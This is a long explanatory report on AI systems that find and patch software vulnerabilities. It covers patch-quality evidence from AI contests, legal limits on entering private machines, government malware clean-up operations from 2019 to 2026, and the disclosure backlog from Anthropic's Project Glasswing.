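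A patch that slightly changes a program's behaviour may be only an annoyance on a web page, but it can do more harm in control software, where other equipment may rely on the exact timing or format of a message. The tests supplied with a program usually cover only what its developers thought to check. Zhang and colleagues found a patch for an image library that stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edge of pictures the wrong colour, an error no test had caught.

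OpenAI's low rollback rate for its agents' fixes doesn't show how often those fixes remove the flaw. Engineers roll back a patch when they notice that it has broken something, so a patch that leaves the flaw in place without breaking anything gives them no reason to roll it back.

Some fairly inexpensive methods catch more false fixes. The more accurate finalists in 2025 tested patches against several crashing inputs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. Shellphish ran a fuzzer for five minutes after each patch, and all the patches it submitted were correct, although it submitted relatively few. Team Atlanta got better results by having several agents patch the same flaw and having another choose among the patches that passed. Three candidates were usually enough. Even with these methods, someone who knows the program is still needed, particularly when its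 correct behaviour isn't written down anywhere.

### The record of patching agents

Outside contests, a program's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from its CodeMender agent in six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code (TechRadar, *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*). Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, according to Google DeepMind (2025), so the 72 fixes are the joint work of the agent and its reviewers. The figure doesn't give an acceptance rate because it leaves out rejected patches.

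In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. When the service finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, it can now attach a patch to the report. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that were not worth the time it took to review them. Google's engineers are checking each patch during the trial period, and the service sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Google also began selling CodeMender to companies that month. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reported that CodeMender builds and runs exploits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls.

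OpenAI renamed its security agent from Aardvark to Codex Security in March 2026, according to *Introducing Aardvark*. Its numbers are far larger and harder to interpret. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because many false fixes pass automatic checks. Neither number shows how many of the patches Codex wrote or how many machines received them.

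In the first five days of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, it found hundreds of issues for review, and participating projects merged dozens of patches. The fact that a project accepted a patch doesn't prove that the patch is correct. Mierczuk and colleagues used two patches from Patch the Planet as a case study in the limits of AI patching.

Other groups count patches before anyone has accepted them. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects by June 2026, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It plans to combine duplicate reports, send them to maintainers in batches, and rebuild the affected software with the patches before publishing the flaws. Users who switch to the rebuilt versions could then be exposed for less time after disclosure.

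### From a patch to a repaired machine

The 2016 contest tested the installation of patches more rigorously than the 2025 contest did. In 2016 a system had to run its patched programs on its own server and lost points at once if they slowed down, whereas in 2025 it sent its patch to the judges and moved on to the next task. A bad patch could not interrupt anyone's water or medical treatment in either contest.

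The 2025 final is also weak evidence about infrastructure because the 43 patched flaws were all in software such as file readers and network tools. DARPA chose projects that matter to critical infrastructure, and the scored ones included three healthcare programs, but the organisers planted no flaws in those three. Five more projects didn't count towards the scores because they lacked the small test programs that fuzzers need. These included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices with built-in computers.

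An ARPA-H official hoped the systems would help make ransomware attacks across hospitals "a thing of the past", The Record reported in *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA recognised that writing patches was only part of the job. It required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated them into software used in real infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues expect adoption to take work because the contest systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, which few volunteer maintainers can afford.

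A utility with a good patching agent might not want to wait for the maintainer or the vendor. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier imagined networks in which AI agents continuously find and patch flaws. He pointed out that vendors currently control when customers get security patches, so letting buyers patch software themselves would require different licence agreements. It would also raise questions about compatibility, the right to repair and liability, which he saw as matters of policy rather than technology.

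If the town's agent patches the vendor's flawed control-room program, the town may break its licence or lose its support contract. The vendor's next update could remove the patch or conflict with it, and the vendor could blame any later failure on the town's changes. A new licence could allow emergency patches and require the vendor to keep supporting customers who make them, but vendors would have little reason to offer such terms unless customers or regulators insisted. Vendors could also reasonably object that they can't test updates against a different home-made version at every utility.

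Changing the licence would not give the agent the knowledge and tools it needs to patch the software. Schneier doubted that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program. He thought it would be harder still for an AI outside the vendor's development process. A commenter on his essay wrote that his team's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, cost $100,000 per licence, and that he did not expect to let bots use it freely. Another commenter wrote that in fields such as safety, rules prevent organisations from installing a fix as soon as they have one, and that those rules would take years to change.

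As a fallback for old software that nobody can patch reliably, Schneier proposes an AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the program. The flaw would remain, but the owner could install the AI without changing the vendor's code.

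## Governments that enter private machines to clean them, 2019 to 2026

A patching agent still needs permission to change somebody else's computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, and Max Butler's prison sentence shows that wanting to repair it is no defence. Most countries have similar laws. Since 2019, however, police and intelligence services have removed malware from very large numbers of private computers, mostly without asking the owners but with the approval of judges or prosecutors.

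### What researchers may do without a warrant

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws in devices in order to extort their owners doesn't qualify.

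The word "correct" is surprising because, read literally, it might protect someone like Alexey, who added firewall rules to strangers' routers. It would less plausibly cover Butler, who left back doors behind, or the author of a worm that restarts whatever machines it reaches.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' notes, the policy doesn't affect civil liability, and researchers can't rely on it as a firm assurance. An owner can sue under the CFAA over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The security company Rapid7 believes such lawsuits threaten honest researchers much more often than prosecution does.

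Rapid7's *Proposed security researcher protection under CFAA* proposes a legal defence against these lawsuits. A researcher would have to minimise damage, report any flaw to the owner or the US cyber agency before telling anyone else, and wait a reasonable time before publishing. Rapid7 kept the defence narrow because criminals would also claim good intentions. The defence would not apply if the research injured somebody, threatened public health or safety, or might have interfered with a patient's care. Those exceptions cover most of what could go wrong at a water plant or a hospital, so even this proposal to protect researchers would leave people who test infrastructure uninvited open to lawsuits.

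Companies can also promise not to sue. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, has offered them standard wording for such a promise since 2022, covering ordinary software. In January 2026 it added a version for tests of AI systems. According to HackerOne (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the new version was needed because the 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

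This promise covers only tests of AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, not tests that an AI carries out on other people's computers. If a researcher is testing a company's AI agent and the agent ends up in a water utility's network, the company can't excuse the intrusion on the utility's behalf.

### Clean-ups through the intruder's own controls

In March 2019 the antivirus company Avast was studying Retadup, a worm that mostly used its victims' Windows computers to mine cryptocurrency. Infected computers regularly checked a control server for commands. Avast discovered that a particular reply from the server would make the worm destroy itself without running any new code on the victim's machine. According to Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*, the company took this idea to the French Gendarmerie because most of the control servers were in France.

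Avast tested the method on its own machines while the Gendarmerie presented the plan to a prosecutor. They had to work quietly because if the worm's creators had learned of the plan, they might have sent ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers for a last profit. The prosecutor agreed in July, and the Gendarmerie replaced the control server with its own. Several thousand infected computers contacted it in the first second. By the time Avast published its account, the operation had neutralised over 850,000 infections.

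A French prosecutor had approved a change to computers that were mostly in Latin America. Avast's timeline includes no step for telling the owners or asking their governments. The operation also didn't protect the computers from later worms. Retadup spread mainly through shortcuts disguised as the user's own folders on shared or removable drives, and over 85% of its victims had no antivirus software beyond what came with Windows.

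Police used a similar method in January 2021 against Emotet, which spread through spam and then installed other criminals' programs. Emotet had disabled one North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, over 45,000 of them in the United States. Foreign police took over servers in their own countries and replaced Emotet with a file they had written, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but left in place any other malware that Emotet had already installed.

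On 25 April the police code uninstalled Emotet. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) estimated that roughly a million systems were still infected, while the German federal police had counted more than 50,000 systems contacting police servers, though the two figures may measure different things. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which found that the uninstaller deleted the entries that kept Emotet running, then tried and failed to move the program's file. That bug seems to have been harmless, but the police had sent it to every machine at once. WaterISAC also noted some uncertainty about whether the removal extended to computers in the United States.

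### The Exchange servers

In April 2021 the FBI itself removed malicious code from American companies' servers. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the operation novel in its note *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code*.

Hackers had been using zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' e-mail. On each server they left a web shell, a small program that let them return and run commands on it. More groups joined in after Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released a patch in early March, much as Rescorla's argument would predict. Owners cleaned thousands of servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month.

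According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI removed one early hacking group's remaining web shells by sending a command through each one that made the server delete only that web shell. The FBI did not look for other malware or patch the flaws, so an attacker could use the same flaws to install a new web shell the next day.

Installing the patch would have protected the servers better, but it would have been a much bigger change to an e-mail system that the FBI did not run. Deleting one file whose name and location the agents already knew carried little risk.

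SecurityWeek reported that the owners did not know about the operation while it was happening. Afterwards the FBI e-mailed those whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest. A careful administrator might well have thought the unexpected e-mail was a scam.

### Routers

In the router operations, the FBI also changed settings on some devices. Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group, had built the Cyclops Blink botnet out of firewalls and routers. The Justice Department said that the manufacturer WatchGuard released removal tools on the same day in February 2022 that governments published a warning about the botnet. According to SC Magazine, most users with infected devices had still not fixed them by mid-March, when a court let the FBI act without their consent.

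The FBI removed the malware from the firewalls that Sandworm used to control the rest of the botnet. The FBI also closed the ports through which Sandworm managed those firewalls remotely, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Shut Down Russia-linked "Cyclops Blink" Botnet That Infected Thousands of Devices*. This resembles Alexey's repair and has the same drawback, since owners may use those ports too.

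In December 2023 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was using to hide its access to American energy, water, communications and transport systems. It also blocked the routers' connections to the machines controlling them. Nearly all were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the Justice Department. The FBI sent its commands through the botnet's own channel, but the routers' weaknesses remained, and a restart or factory reset could open them to reinfection (The Hacker News, 2026). Hajime had the same problem with cameras, but its author kept going back in, while the FBI's permission to enter ended with its warrant.

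The Justice Department (2024) said that a similar operation in January 2024 neutralised a network of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using. Later that year the department announced that it had disrupted a second Chinese botnet.

### PlugX and the operations of 2026

PlugX was spying software that a Chinese state-backed group had put on thousands of Windows computers, many of them in homes. The French security company Sekoia.io found a way to send infected computers a command that deleted it. The FBI tested the command and concluded that it affected nothing else on the computer. The Justice Department reported that between August 2024 and 3 January 2025 the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Owners did not know about the deletions at the time, according to SecurityWeek (2025), and heard about them afterwards through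 their internet providers, if at all.

The most ambitious American repair came in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had stolen the passwords of thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. It had changed their settings so that some users who tried to open services such as Outlook e-mail reached a Russian imitation that collected their passwords. The FBI reset those settings on routers in the United States and blocked the way the Russians had first got in. An FBI official said the operation was meant to "harden compromised routers across the United States".

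The Justice Department says that the government tested the commands extensively on the affected models, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and that owners can reverse the changes with the reset button or through the router's settings page. These are good safeguards against a faulty repair, at least for home routers. The announcement doesn't say how many routers were repaired.

Two operations in 2026 cleaned websites instead. In June, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany acted against SocGholish, a criminal program that hacked WordPress sites and showed their visitors fake software updates. The Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* reports that they removed malware and back doors from 14,971 sites, including those of restaurants and garages, and told the owners to change their passwords.

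The police could only warn the owners of many more sites. Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit group that sends out such warnings, reported 1,441,695 cases in which the criminals had a working username and password for a site. Police cleaned about one site for every 96 such cases. Most of the other sites may never have contained malware, but the criminals could log in to any site, cleaned or not, whose owner hadn't changed the password.

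In November an international operation cleaned 681 infected websites to disrupt Gootloader, malware that criminals had used in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) mentions over 100 servers. One server can host many sites, so the two figures may describe the same work.

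| Operation | Who approved it | Machines cleaned | Was the way in closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup, 2019 | A French prosecutor | Over 850,000 infections | No |
| Emotet, 2021 | Authorities in several countries | Between 50,000 and about a million | No |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | A US court | Hundreds | No |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | A US court | Firewalls controlling a botnet of thousands | Yes, by closing ports |
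| Volt Typhoon's routers, 2023 | A US court | Hundreds | No |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | A US court | About 4,258 | No |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | A US court | Not published | Yes, until the owner resets the router |
| SocGholish, 2026 | Authorities in four countries | 14,971 websites | Only if owners changed passwords |
| Gootloader, 2026 | A US court, for the American part | 681 websites, or over 100 servers | Left to owners |

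Governments don't always touch the infected machines. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had hijacked more than three million devices, and American investigators seized the servers and web domains that ran them (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). By the end of August the security company CrowdStrike and several governments had cut off Sality, a botnet that had existed since 2003. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the operation left the clean-up to internet providers and national response teams, which Shadowserver is helping to find and warn the victims. Leaving the machines alone avoids the risk of breaking them, but the malware stays until the owner removes it.

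None of these accounts, which come mostly from the agencies that did the work, reports any harm to an owner's machine. The agencies knew exactly which program they were removing, made small changes, and in several cases tested them first, which helps explain why their record is so much better than Welchia's. Some harm may have gone unreported, because an owner whose router failed the week it was cleaned would probably have blamed the router, especially if the notice arrived months later or never. Nobody seems to have independently checked a sample of the cleaned machines.

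### One warrant for thousands of computers

The American operations depend on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Until December 2016, judges could generally approve searches only in their own districts, which was impractical for botnets spread across the country. Since then, a single judge has been able to issue a warrant for remote searches in a hacking investigation if the computers are in five or more districts and have already been damaged without authorization. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, though a court can let them wait. The Record reported that officials in the PlugX case got permission in August and were able to delay public disclosure until January.

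Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change in 2016 because it would let one judge authorize the government to hack a vast number of computers, most of them belonging to crime victims, and because the government might damage those computers. Single judges have since authorized operations on thousands of computers, though not millions. None of the operations that the government has described damaged the computers.

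The rule's wording is also a problem, because it lets investigators search computers and "seize or copy" information but doesn't mention deleting it. When the FBI copies a web shell and then deletes it, one can reasonably call that a seizure. It is harder to say what the FBI seizes when it closes a port or corrects a router's settings. Such repairs may be sensible, but Congress never clearly gave investigators the power to make them.

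Appeals courts have had little opportunity to decide whether a warrant can authorize the government to enter private machines and remove malware. The judge who issues the warrant hears only from the government, and an owner who learns about the operation later has suffered no harm and has no reason to pay a lawyer to challenge it. The first serious legal challenge will probably come when an operation causes damage.

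### Canada and Japan

In May 2024 Justice Catherine Kane of Canada's Federal Court let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) enter servers, home-office routers and household devices such as doorbells and televisions that were part of two foreign botnets. CSIS could alter or destroy the botnets' data on these devices and disconnect the devices from the network. The public learned of the warrant in June 2026, when the court released a censored version of her reasons. *Federal Court discloses first decision on cyber ‘threat reduction measures’* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that it was the first cyber warrant of its kind.

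CSIS needed the warrant because its plan would probably have been a crime without one. Narcity's *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* (2026), a Canadian Press story, reports that the warrant lasted 120 days and the court renewed it once. A CSIS official had told the judge that the botnets' controllers could use them to probe, attack and possibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

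The judge limited the operation to devices. CSIS could not try to identify their users or intercept what they were doing, and had to destroy any personal data it collected by accident. The Hacker News notes that the public ruling does not make clear whether CSIS ever notified the owners. It also cites a report that CSIS had collected IP addresses for its application without a warrant, weeks after the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

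An FBI agent who wants a Rule 41 warrant must show that a crime has already happened. CSIS had to show a threat, a standard that suits preemptive work better but comes with more secrecy. Americans whose computers the FBI cleaned could read about the PlugX operation within days of the last warrant's expiry, while Canadians waited about two years to learn of the CSIS operation.

Japan went further with its active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025. It lets specially appointed police officers, and in some cases the military, enter a computer being used for a serious cyberattack and neutralise it, for example by deleting the attacking program. The computer can be abroad. An independent commission normally has to approve the operation in advance, but the officers can act first and report afterwards if there is no time. The law also lets the government analyse some internet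 traffic that crosses Japan's borders to find these computers, and requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents.

The Japanese law therefore applies more widely than the American rule and lets officials act faster. But it targets computers that take part in an attack, which may well belong to innocent people whose servers or routers a hacker has taken over. It does not give the police a general power to enter a Japanese power company's systems and look for flaws that nobody has exploited.

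### What a warning achieves

A government that finds a vulnerable machine can tell the owner. Notifying owners requires no warrant and breaks nothing, so its success rate matters.

In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL provided a good test of whether warning operators leads them to patch. About three weeks after the flaw became public, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, split them randomly into two groups and e-mailed only one. A little over a week later, 39.5% of the e-mailed group had patched, against 26.8% of the other. The warning made patching about 47% more likely, or roughly one extra repair for every eight operators warned, but about 60% of those warned had still not patched, even though the flaw was widely known.

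In 2016, Frank Li and colleagues tested different ways of warning owners about problems such as industrial control equipment exposed to the internet. Detailed messages sent directly to the owner worked best. An additional 11% of contacts acted, compared with those who received no warning, but most people still did not fix the problem.

Restricting the connections of customers with infected devices works better than only notifying them. Orçun Çetin and colleagues (2019) studied customers of a Dutch internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. Some customers got only an e-mail, which had no measurable effect. The provider put others in a "walled garden", which restricts a customer's connection and displays a warning until the customer deals with the infection. Within two weeks, 92% of the infections in that group were gone. More than half of the infections in the comparison groups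 also disappeared, probably in part because a restart removes Mirai, so the walled garden accounts for only some of the 92%. The approach is promising for home cameras, but nobody would want to cut off a hospital's connection to make it deal with an infection.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up, and also warns others when it notices a flaw that ransomware gangs are using. In 2023 it sent 1,754 ransomware warnings, and owners patched, protected or disconnected the device in 852 cases, or 49%. CISA had no comparison group, and if its recipients resembled the server operators in the Heartbleed experiment, many would have acted anyway.

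It is often hard to find out whom to warn. A scan reveals an internet address, and only the internet provider knows which customer is using it. Since 2021 CISA has been able to order providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system that appears to belong to critical infrastructure, but Congress excluded home computers and household routers. Other groups help notify victims after police seize criminals' data. DIVD's *Victim Notification Operation Endgame* (2026) describes a Dutch group notifying people whose websites or passwords were in the seized SocGholish data.

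The FBI entered the Exchange servers and the Cyclops Blink firewalls only after public warnings, patches and free removal tools had failed to clear many of the infections. But most owners of Exchange servers with web shells removed the shells without the FBI's help, so it had far fewer servers to enter.

### Machines that nobody has hacked yet

A preemptive programme would have to reach machines before an intruder does, and none of these operations did that. Suppose two neighbours owned the same TP-Link router with the same flaw, and Russian hackers had taken over only one of the routers. In April 2026 the FBI could repair the hijacked router, but the rule for botnet warrants did not apply to the other because nobody had damaged it.

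Cleaning an infected machine also differs technically from hardening a healthy one. In most of these operations, the police sent their commands through a channel that the intruder had built, such as a web shell or an update server, and they knew what the malware was and how it would respond. A healthy machine has no such channel, so to get into one without the owner's help, the police would have to exploit a vulnerability themselves. To harden it, they would have to change the owner's software instead of deleting malware.

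Courts have approved the removal of specific malicious programs from machines that intruders had already reached, sometimes with a small change to keep the intruders out. These approvals do not allow an AI system to search a stranger's network for unknown flaws. If the FBI suspected that the town's control-room program had such a flaw, it could not describe to a judge what it wanted to seize. CISA can use its power to identify owners before any attack, but once it has the utility's name, it can only contact the utility.

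## AI finds flaws faster than they are fixed, 2026

People can look for flaws in their own software, or in open-source code that anyone can read, without a warrant. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and gave other organisations a model for searching their own systems. By November it knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers.

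### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown vulnerabilities and build exploits for many of them with almost no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April 7 launch announcement, lists some of the early finds, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the same security-focused system that Ozment and Schechter had studied, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the flawed line of FFmpeg code five million times without catching the problem.

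Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because attackers could use the same skills, and the company did not yet have safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic wrote in a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no other company had strong enough safeguards either.

Anthropic first gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened its strongest models to any security professional who qualified, with three levels of access.

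Glasswing's partners search their own software and often repair it without telling anyone. Anthropic searches open-source projects, and its public dashboard covers only that work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, points out that repairs Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products don't appear there. The dashboard therefore understates what Glasswing has repaired, but outsiders can't measure the rest of the project.

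### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced and no one has checked yet. Six outside security firms reproduce each candidate, decide whether it is a real flaw and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainer responds, and as patched when the maintainer releases a fix.

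Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Until it can safely publish the details of a finding, the ledger shows only a hash, a string of characters computed from those details. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once the details are published, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic hasn't altered them.

These are the dashboard's counts for November 2, from Anthropic (2026), with the rates they imply.

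| Stage | Findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't reviewed. The programme puts the more serious findings first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The rate also includes bugs that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix.

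Only 1,862 of the reported findings went through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that some may be false. Anthropic and the firms have yet to report many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity.

Some evidence on the quality of unreviewed AI bug reports comes from OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October to send such reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). VulnCheck looked at 34 of these reports that curl had published. The maintainers had assessed 25 of them and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

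If all 3,225 direct reports were that poor, only about 770 of them would describe real flaws. Even then, the 629 patches would cover only about 24% of the real flaws reported, instead of 12%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because bounty hunters had been searching curl for years and the easy flaws were gone.

VulnCheck gives a much lower number of repairs, 217, the number of findings the ledger marked as fixed on the same date. But the ledger's label is probably incomplete, because VulnCheck itself had traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that part of it is correct and part depends on an interpretation the numbers don't support.

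### What changed between May and November

Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list the day after they appeared, which lets readers compare them with the later ones (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
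| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled and the number of unpatched ones tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches a day. They would have had to release patches more than six times as fast to keep the backlog from growing. If the reports had stopped on November 2, maintainers would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog at the same pace.

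The 12.4% looks worse than it is because maintainers have had little time to fix the flaws in recent reports, but lack of time cannot explain most of the backlog. Every report in the May column was at least 164 days old by November, well past the 90 days that Anthropic then allowed before publication. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover only 39% of them, so at least 967 still had no known patch. Some of those were surely false or not worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

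The early figures suggest that maintainers chose sensibly which flaws to fix first. By May they had patched 75 of the roughly 530 flaws of high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because most of the unpatched flaws were less severe.

None of these numbers counts repaired machines. Anthropic warns that the release of a patch doesn't guarantee that many people have installed it.

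### Owners with staff and owners without

Some organisations have kept up well. According to Anthropic, Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and repaired the 271 vulnerabilities that turned up, more than ten times the number that an older Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of those fixes should reach users without anyone visiting a machine. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic does not say how many of the 2,000 bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

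Business customers used another Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. The model they used was less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed mostly to companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer. Consistent with this, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes, although an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability.

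An owner with paid engineers can move them from other work when reports arrive, and the same engineer can often read the report, change the code and install the result. A volunteer maintainer has a fixed amount of free time, and other people decide when to install the patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

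A serious bug took an average of two weeks to patch, according to the May update. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, so it may understate the delay. Two weeks per bug is also a much heavier burden for a project with 50 bugs than for a project with one.

Anthropic has tried to reduce maintainers' work by attaching a patch or a workaround to a report where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with them before sending a project many findings. Even with a patch attached, the maintainer still has to understand the flaw well enough to judge the fix, because many machine-written patches pass their tests and are still wrong.

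### How soon attacks follow a patch

Slow repairs matter more when attackers are quick. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, previously gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. On November 13 it abolished the extra 30 days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that AI has made it so easy to work out a flaw from its patch that defenders can reasonably assume attackers need no time to do it. She thinks that withholding the details after a patch is released gives users a false sense of secrecy.

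Project Zero will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in some programs where it once found a few a year, and that other people are now more likely to find the same ones.

If attackers really need no time, disclosure costs more in Rescorla's calculation, especially for owners who install patches slowly.

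But an attacker who could exploit a flaw immediately may never do so, and VulnCheck knows of only two flaws found by Anthropic that have led to attacks. Silvanovich calls her assumption an imperfect model. It is a good basis for planning, because a utility cannot know which flaws attackers will choose, but a forecast based on it would greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

### An urgent repair in November

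Many banks, airlines and hospitals use the software that runs programs written in Java, a programming language. In October 2026 a security start-up called Calif told Oracle, the company behind Java, about serious flaws it had found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif then worked with government agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate the fixes.

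On November 17, Oracle released a patch and CISA told organisations to install it immediately. The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026) found no evidence of attacks by the next day. By then, about 25 security and software companies had published their own notices.

Oracle had a patch ready within seven weeks of hearing about the problem, and the details apparently stayed secret until then, which is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to work. But it took five governments and some of the world's largest companies, and nobody could assemble such a group for each of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog.

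The patch was also only the start of the repair. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, often inside products bought from other vendors, so a company may have to find every copy and then wait for those vendors to update their products. Bruce Dang of Calif said that big companies would "have their work cut out". One day without attacks is little evidence of how many of them finished in time.

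Some owners reacted more drastically to an earlier discovery. In October, researchers using models from OpenAI and Google found two flaws, both more than ten years old, in PHP, a language that runs about 70% of websites. After the disclosure, companies and government agencies took websites offline as a precaution. Taking a website offline can be a good way to gain time to fix the flaws, but a hospital would find it much harder to switch off its patient records.

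### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could only protect defenders for as long as nobody else released a similar model without effective safeguards.

Other American models caught up quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similarly large jumps in ability in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By June, OpenAI had a specialised version that did better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios added that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without any of these models. Still, these models were closed, so their developers could watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

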